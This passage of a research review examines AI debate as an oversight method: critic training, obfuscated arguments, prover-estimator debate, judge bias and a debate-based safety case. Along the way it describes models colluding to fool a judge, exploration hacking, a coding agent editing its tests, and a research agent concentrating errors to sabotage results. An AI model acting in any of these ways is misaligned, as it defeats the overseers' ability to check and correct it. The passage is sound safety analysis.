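The experiments put very different amounts of pressure on the models. Arcadia Alignment asked its judge for a single word, "yes" or "no", and used the probability of "yes" as the score. To optimise the critic, the researchers simulated drawing ten criticisms at random from a pool of 50 and keeping the one that lowered the score most. If the criticisms are ranked from 1 (least damaging) to 50 (most damaging), the chance of ending up with the one ranked k is

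(k / 50)^10 − ((k − 1) / 50)^10.

This procedure picks the most damaging criticism 18% of the time and one of the five most damaging 65% of the time, compared with 2% and 10% for a random choice. But every criticism still comes from the untrained model, so selection is unlikely to find a tactic that the model almost never uses, whereas training can build one up over many updates.

The critics' instructions may also explain part of the difference. Arcadia Alignment forbade its critic to concede, whereas Google DeepMind's usual instructions told the critic to confirm any solution in which it found no material flaw. If the frozen critic had those instructions, it may have endorsed wrong answers whenever it missed the error. Kenton and colleagues say little about these runs, so this is only a possibility.

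Arcadia Alignment's average also combines questions with different results. Optimising the critic helped on five of the ten programming questions, mainly because the stronger criticisms more often included an input on which the program supposedly failed. It hurt on a question where even the strongest critic could not find such an input. The overall result was similar on 30 randomly chosen questions and with other models, but the researchers say they have not settled whether optimising the critic is useful. They suggest testing harder questions and putting more pressure on the helper.

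In a follow-up analysis posted with the study, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary criticisms helped a lot, but picking the most damaging one added little, except on programming questions with rebuttals.

For example, suppose a successful criticism lowers the judge's score for a program to 0.1, and a failed one leaves it at 0.9. Suppose also that out of ten criticisms, six succeed against a wrong program, and one misleading criticism succeeds against a correct program.

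| | Average score | Score after the most damaging criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 0.82 | 0.1 |
| Wrong program | 0.42 | 0.1 |

The average across criticisms separates the two programs clearly, but the most damaging criticism makes them look equally bad, because one persuasive falsehood is enough to discredit the correct program. If this carries over to training, developers might do better collecting several ordinary criticisms of each answer than training one devil's advocate to be as damaging as possible. However, they would have to pay for the extra criticisms and verdicts, and the helper might still learn what an unchanging critic misses.

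In *RLAC*, for example, when the coding critic was left untrained, its tests became minor variations on earlier ones, and the helper learned to avoid them by simplifying its programs instead of fixing the bugs. The helper's score on a standard programming benchmark rose from 91.5% to 92.1%, compared with 93.3% when the critic trained too.

In the biography experiment with the smaller model, the helper was slightly more accurate with an untrained critic, getting 82.5% of its facts right compared with 81.7% with a trained one. But it also learned to write less. Its biographies contained an average of 17.8 correct facts instead of 21.6, and 3.8 wrong facts instead of 4.8, so a reader who cares mainly about avoiding errors might prefer them. The untrained critic was clearly worse at finding mistakes. The share of the facts it challenged that were actually correct soon reached about 81%, while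 the trained critic's share rose more slowly, to about 60%.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that an untrained critic can still help with individual verdicts when the judge is capable enough. A developer could start training with an untrained critic and have specialists regularly check a sample of its objections. If the share of objections that identify real errors falls much faster than the helper's own error rate, the helper has probably learned to make errors the critic misses, and the critic needs training or replacing.

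### Devil's advocates in human groups

Organisations have long appointed people to argue against a plan, and psychologists have tested whether this improves decisions. *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (Schwenk, 1990) combined the results of laboratory experiments. Some participants received only an expert's recommendation. Others also received a critique of it (devil's advocacy) or a rival plan based on opposing assumptions (dialectical inquiry). Devil's advocacy led to better decisions than the recommendation alone, but dialectical inquiry did not clearly do so. Devil's advocacy resembles the attack form and dialectical inquiry resembles the rival-answer form, so the result is mildly encouraging for the attack form.

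*Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared a sincere dissenter with several kinds of assigned devil's advocate. The sincere dissenter did more to stimulate good and original ideas than any of the assigned ones. In related work, Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues found that people who heard an assigned devil's advocate tended to think of more reasons for what they already believed.

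These results suggest a weakness in the training scheme. A judge who knows that the devil's advocate has to object may dismiss a true objection as part of the role. The Google DeepMind judge received an explicit warning of this kind. A critic that can agree, and is rewarded for being right, is closer to a sincere dissenter.

The comparison is limited because Nemeth's experiments measured the ideas people came up with, not whether a judge recognised a correct answer. The human devil's advocates also didn't practise on the same listener thousands of times with a reward for every vote they won, so these studies can't show how such practice would affect their honesty. And a critic's sincerity may not affect a language-model judge's decisions the way it affects people's. Researchers could test this by giving judges identical criticisms and telling only half the judges that the critic had been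 required to object.

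## Which failures could remain even with a careful judge?

A careful judge can check an objection before accepting it, but she can only rule on what the two models show her. Her care makes little difference if neither model can find the error in an argument, or if neither mentions it. It also makes little difference if people disagree about the right verdict, or if she correctly answers a different question from the one she was supposed to decide.

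### An error that neither side can find

Suppose the helper defends its payroll program with an argument of 1,000 small steps, each about one line of code or one clause of the contract. One step is false, and neither model can identify it. The devil's advocate can predict with fair confidence that the program is wrong, because it has processed thousands of similar programs, but it can't show the owner that experience. It can only estimate that each step has about a one in a thousand chance of being false.

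The owner can judge any single step perfectly, but she only has time to check 20, so she has a 2% chance of finding the error. If she starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the program is faulty, checking 20 steps and finding nothing wrong lowers that to 49.5%. To get it down to 10%, she would have to check almost 890 steps. A correct program with an equally long argument would look much the same to her, because a dishonest devil's advocate could also say that there must be a mistake somewhere.

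*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) called these obfuscated arguments. Barnes and Christiano had run debates between people about physics problems and found rules against several other tricks. For example, to stop a debater from changing what an ambiguous statement meant, their rules for models let the opponent question a copy of the debater saved when it made the statement. They found no fix for obfuscated arguments, which they could apparently construct for every physics problem they were studying.

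Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. An honest debater can show that the number has factors with a test that doesn't find them. A dishonest one picks a number X and claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but a debater that could always tell which one is false could also factor the number, and no publicly known method can do that in a reasonable time.

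Barnes and Christiano expect that a judge could learn to distrust this argument, since finding the factors is much harder than checking the test. Honest and dishonest physics arguments were harder to tell apart. Even the honest ones ran to dozens of steps, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a step to side with the honest debater. Barnes and Christiano concluded that debate can support a long argument only if random checks would probably find a single flaw, or if it would take many flaws to make the argument fail.

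### Estimating where the error might be

In the usual game, the devil's advocate has to point to the false step. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, designed a game in which it only has to say how likely each step is to be true. The helper plays the prover and the devil's advocate plays the estimator:

1. The helper answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
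2. The helper says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right. It also breaks the question into a few smaller claims that together settle it.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The rules compare what these probabilities imply about the question with the estimator's earlier probability. If they differ in the direction the helper predicted, the helper gains and the estimator loses the same amount. If they differ the other way, the helper loses.
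5. The helper picks one of the smaller claims, and the process repeats with larger rewards.
6. The human judges the last claim, and the reward depends on how far the estimator's probability was from her verdict.

This is the game that Guan and Hou tried to train, though they rewarded their estimator only for accuracy.

Suppose the helper's argument consists of ten claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither model knows which. In the older game, the devil's advocate has to guess which claim is false, so the helper wins 90% of the time. In the new game, the estimator gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. The helper says this is too low and picks a claim for the judge. Nine times out of ten the claim is true and the helper gains 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and one time in ten it is false and the helper loses 0.9, so the helper's average gain is zero.

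If the helper correctly identifies all ten claims as true, the estimator loses 0.1 every time by giving the same estimates. But it can also use them to reject a correct program for this small penalty. If the estimates specify that exactly one of the ten claims is false, they imply that the program is certainly wrong, even though each is off by only ten percentage points.

The guarantee for honest helpers therefore needs a limit on how much small errors can grow, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues call stability. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each claim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong,

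P(the combined answer is wrong) ≤ ρε.

When all ten claims have to be true, ρ is 10. Arguments from many pieces of evidence can be much more stable. Suppose the question is whether most studies find that a drug works, and 40 of 60 do. At least ten of the 40 have to be wrong for the majority to be lost, so ρ is only 4. But if 50 of 99 studies support the drug, one mistake among the 50 changes the answer, and ρ is 50.

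If the helper can answer every claim and its argument is stable, it earns on average at least

1 / ρ^(d+1),

whatever the estimator does, where d sets the number of rounds. Against any helper, honest or not, there is an estimator that holds the average reward to at most

P(the helper's answer is correct) / ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a small error. A helper that is right 80% of the time can therefore expect only about 80% of the honest reward. This limit doesn't depend on stability. An unstable argument simply loses, even if it is correct, so the protocol gives up some usefulness to avoid rewarding falsehoods. That would rule out many mathematical proofs, for which Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using a computer proof checker instead.

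The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, but not that training would find it. The procedure for constructing one needs the right answers at every step, so it can't be run on questions that nobody can grade. Each extra claim per round also makes the estimator about eight times larger, so the helper can use only a few claims at a time. In July 2026 the researchers corrected an error in the main theorem caused by their original definition of stability.

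When Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol in the post *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Barnes commented that she was impressed by the technical work but that it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Experiments haven't settled whether they are. Guan and Hou's models failed to learn the game, and the debates were short and had no deliberately hidden flaws.

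*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026) describes a successor that removes some of the protocol's weaknesses. The devil's advocate chooses which claim to challenge, but can also win by showing that the argument depends too heavily on individual claims. Suppose the helper says that 40 of 60 studies support the drug, but there is actually no majority. At least ten of those 40 claims must be false, so one picked at random is false at least a quarter of the time. If each study also rests on 60 claims of the same kind, and each of those on 60 more, the devil's advocate has at least a 1 in 64 chance of following the error to the lowest level. About 300 debates would catch it 99% of the time, although the lowest level contains 216,000 claims.

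This guarantee holds for every question, not just on average, and each side can follow the same honest strategy whatever the other does. But Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it can use the human's verdicts but not any assumptions about how she reaches them. Long arguments that a single mistake would overturn therefore still take a lot of work to check, even with a judge who is never wrong.

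### Two copies of the same model

When one network plays both roles, the devil's advocate may miss an error for the same reason the helper made it. A model that misreads the contract when writing the payroll program will probably misread it again when criticising the program. The owner then hears no objection, even though neither side is hiding anything.

Models can find some of their own mistakes, as the critics did in Elasky and colleagues' experiments. Using a different model as the devil's advocate might catch more, but models trained on similar data may share misconceptions. Any remaining errors that both models share would be hard to notice in training, because the reward looks the same as it does for a correct answer.

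The two models could also cooperate, with the devil's advocate detecting an error but not mentioning it. A constant-sum reward discourages this. Suppose the judge would accept a faulty program if nobody objected. If the devil's advocate stays silent, it earns 0 and the helper earns 1. If it explains the error and wins six of the eight votes, it earns 0.75, so training makes the objection more likely.

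This method works only if both models are trying to win. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that models that are already somewhat misaligned could easily cooperate to fool the judge. They plan to start with models that don't yet do this, and to keep cooperation from developing by rewarding each model for exposing the other. That is a reasonable way to begin, but training can only reinforce objections that the devil's advocate actually makes. The plan therefore gives no assurance about a model that already values another aim more than winning, especially when its opponent is a copy with the same aim.

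Exploration hacking is when a model avoids a strategy so that training won't reinforce it. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) suggest looking for evidence that the models are not passing up substantial rewards. For example, developers could freeze the helper and train the devil's advocate further. If the helper's reward hardly falls, the devil's advocate probably had no strong objections left to find. But this test could fail if the devil's advocate kept avoiding the same objections. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues expect developers to need new methods for examining the inside of a model. They also list coordination between copies of a model as a risk, but have not measured how likely it is.

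### Questions without an agreed answer

If the employment contract doesn't mention the clock change, the owner may have to decide what would be fair. One informed person may think the night shift should earn nine hours' pay, while another may think the extra hour will even out in spring. The debate still produces a winner, even though neither answer is wrong in the way a faulty calculation is.

Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025), in *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, tested five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on about 900 questions of this kind. Some were moral dilemmas, such as whether to paralyse one patient to save four others from paralysis. Others were matters of taste or unsolved scientific questions, such as whether parallel universes exist. The models were used in three roles. In the first, a model answered a question directly and could call it debatable. In the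 second, it compared a written answer for each side, and in the third, it judged a three-round debate between two models. It could declare a tie in either of the last two roles.

The models were usually most neutral when they answered directly, particularly on controversial questions and matters of taste. They took sides much more often when judging debates. This was true for most kinds of question, although two Llama models became more neutral in a few categories. Changing the debaters had little effect on how often a judge declared a tie, so the tendency to take sides seems to have come mostly from the judge.

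A judge may choose a side without thinking the question has one right answer. The instructions for comparing answers asked about qualities such as helpfulness and depth, so a judge could prefer the better-written case. But Radharapu and colleagues also noticed that judges regularly leaned certain ways, such as favouring whatever saves the most lives in moral dilemmas, or answering "no" when scientific evidence was mixed. On the questions with known human responses, the more decisive judges matched the spread of human opinion less well. The models are now old, and nobody trained them on these verdicts, so the study shows a tendency that training might amplify.

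Training can exaggerate the majority view even when the judge reflects public opinion perfectly. Suppose informed people split 60 to 40 on whether the night shift should be paid for nine hours or eight, and the judge's votes split the same way. The helper's average reward is 0.6 for recommending nine hours and 0.4 for recommending eight, so it learns to recommend nine every time, and its answers never reflect the view of the other 40%.

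One way to avoid this is to have the judge decide whether the helper has described the disagreement accurately, including who would lose under each option. People who disagree about fairness might still agree on that. The models in the study were also more neutral when the prompt offered neutrality as an option. But this approach leaves the decision about the payslips to the owner, so it doesn't help if she wants the helper to make such decisions for her. Buhl and colleagues avoid the problem by limiting their proposal to questions without value judgements.

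### Winning debates and doing what people want

Even if all these problems were solved and the helper won only when its answer was correct, it might not be aligned with what people want, Julian Michael argues in *Empirical Progress on Debate*. He says debate leads, at best, to the conclusions that a sufficiently careful and thoughtful person would reach, and a person can be right about the facts without knowing what the user wants. He therefore rejects some people's argument that truthfulness would be enough for alignment because anyone could ask a truthful model what it ought to do.

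People don't always ask for what they want. If the owner asks for a program that follows the contract, and the contract pays by clock time, a correct program will pay eight hours for the nine-hour shift. The judge rightly accepts it, but the owner had forgotten about the clock change and never meant to underpay anyone. Michael calls this the specification gap.

The owner could judge the debates herself, which would give the models better information about what she wants. But different users care about different things, so a debater trained for one user may miss the arguments that matter to another. Developers would also need a model of each user's preferences to stand in for that user during training.

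Michael thinks the biggest difficulty is that people can be wrong about what they want, which he calls the idealization gap. The owner may ask for the cheapest legal payroll and regret it when her best employees leave. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) makes a similar criticism of human feedback, which trains a model on what the supervisor wants immediately rather than what she would want after more thought.

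Michael suggests experiments in which an AI system helps a user reflect on a request and revise it, and the user then says whether the new version is better. Manipulation is again a problem, since the system might have persuaded her to prefer something she would otherwise have rejected. He believes people can make progress on this, but he doesn't claim to have a solution.

Kenton and colleagues avoid much of this objection because they mainly want something more modest, a reward signal that is harder to exploit. For example, a coding agent might discover that it can edit the tests it is supposed to pass. If training rewards this often enough, the agent may learn a general habit of achieving its goal by any available means. A devil's advocate that exposes the edit could prevent the reward, which would be valuable even if the agent still misunderstood what some users wanted.

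The evidence that debate training could prevent harmful habits comes from the mathematics experiment, where debate reduced judge hacking. It is still a hypothesis that the same training would prevent such habits in other work. A somewhat better reward is useful progress if people can notice and correct the remaining mistakes after training. But if the system is capable enough to prevent correction, the reward has to withstand far more optimisation than any experiment has tested.

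### What a safety case based on debate would need

Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute worked out how debate might support a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. They imagine an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. The agent works for perhaps 12 hours in a data centre with no outside connection and sends back a research paper. The developers then reset the data centre.

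Before using the paper, the developers train a version of the model to check it through debate. They run several debates and accept the paper only if it passes all of them. They also use debate to check the agent's actions during the research, and they keep retraining the agent on the verdicts.

Besides good human judgement and a solution to obfuscated arguments, the safety case needs several things that a better judge can't supply.

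| Requirement | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Exploration: the models try the strategies that would earn the most reward | Proposed methods, but no reliable way to show this |
| Convergence: training reaches a point where neither model could gain much from a different strategy | Partial: both models stopped improving in the Google DeepMind runs, but Guan and Hou's models failed to learn |
| Continued training: the error rate stays low while people use the system | A theoretical argument, but no test of debate training in deployment |
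| Tolerance of errors: the few remaining mistakes can't cause serious harm | A plan for one hypothetical setting, with the threat analysis still to do |

Convergence doesn't show that the models have found the best strategies, because they may have stopped improving without trying better ones. Safety depends on knowing which happened, so convergence can't replace evidence that the models explored other strategies.

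Whether a system can tolerate errors depends on how they are distributed across runs as well as how many there are. Suppose the agent takes 1,000 actions per run, makes one bad action per run on average, and needs ten bad actions in a run to sabotage the research. If the errors are independent, fewer than one run in a million contains ten of them. But the average is the same if one run in ten contains ten bad actions and the others contain none. An agent that wanted to cause harm would have a reason to concentrate its errors. Resetting the data centre makes it harder to spread a plan over several runs, but doesn't stop errors from clustering within one.

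*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, the post that summarises the proposal, describes the hoped-for result as solving "outer alignment", the problem of choosing a reward that matches what people want. The safety case itself is narrower than that description, which sounds like the claim Michael rejects. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, leave out questions of value, and restrict the argument to settings where a few mistakes are acceptable. If a single action could cause a disaster, retraining the agent afterwards would be too late.

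*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases in general for departing from practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to identify and reduce hazards, while alignment researchers have tended to use one to justify a system after building it. The debate proposal partly avoids this criticism because Buhl and colleagues wrote it before any such system existed and used it to find missing research. They conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques and that developers would need much better ones before relying on it.
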